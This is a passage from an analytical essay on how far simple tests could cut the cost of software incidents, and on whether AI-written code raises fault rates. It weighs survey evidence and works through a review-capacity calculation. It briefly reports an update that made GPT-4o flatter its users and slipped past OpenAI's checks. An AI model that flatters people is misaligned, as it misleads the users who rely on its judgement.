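Preventing a quarter of incidents could prevent much more or much less than a quarter of the harm. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year, of which 95 cost $1 million each and five cost $100 million each, for a total of $595 million. Preventing 27 small ones would save less than 5% of that, while preventing 24 small ones and three large ones would save 54%. In Yuan's results, bad error handling caused 92% of the catastrophic failures and only 25% of the others, so simple tests may prevent a disproportionate share of the worst crashes.

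The shares also exclude incidents that nobody explained. If a fifth of all severe incidents remained unexplained and tests would have prevented none of them, the 27% share would fall to 21%. Many of the unexplained incidents could also be ordinary faults that are hard to find, but simple tests are least likely to catch those.

The estimate's main limitation is that it covers little learned behaviour. Chen's categories don't include the model itself, so the calculation covers services that fail to respond far more than services that respond badly. The update that made GPT-4o flatter people, for example, passed the checks OpenAI had. A test for flattery is worth writing once a team knows to look for it, but someone first has to decide how much agreement is too much, whereas ordinary tests usually start with a known right answer.

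### Code written by AI

All these estimates assume that engineers will keep introducing faults at about the same rate, although AI tools now write a growing share of their code. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, conducted in July and August 2026. In the survey, 81% said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Respondents estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches live use before their teams fully understand it, and 79% said they were not releasing software any faster than before.

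The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging tools. It recorded what managers believed and did not compare AI-written code with code that people wrote. The headline figure is compatible with a low fault rate because a large company has many incidents. If a company has 20 in six months and each has an 8% chance of involving AI-written code, the chance of at least one such incident is 81%. If AI wrote 30% of that company's code, AI-written code would account for a smaller share of incidents than of code.

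Dauginis and Chen, engineers at CloudKitchens, which provides kitchens for delivery restaurants, give a more favourable account in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. They say they have not yet seen code quality fall as AI writes more of it, and they credit careful human inspection. They expect companies to need lighter safeguards if this continues, and their own company already uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases. Their evidence comes from their own company, and the article promotes its canary system.

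Even if AI makes no more mistakes per change than people do, more mistakes can reach users if it produces more changes than reviewers can read carefully. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week, 5% of them faulty, and careful review catches 60% of the faults. Two faults a week get through. If AI raises the number of changes to 180 and the reviewers can still read only 100 carefully, they might catch 20% of the faults in the other 80. About 5.2 faults a week would then get through, 2.6 times as many as before, from 1.8 times as many changes. To return to two a week, the share of faulty changes would have to fall from 5% to about 1.9%.

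Better automated review would change this calculation, and the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's bug suggests automated review may improve quickly. But in Undo's survey, 93% of the leaders said an AI hallucination had led their engineers to the wrong cause of a problem, so AI tools can also make faults take longer to find. To learn whether AI raises or lowers the fault rate, a company would have to compare the faults per change in AI-written and human-written code from the same project, using reviewers who don't know which is which.
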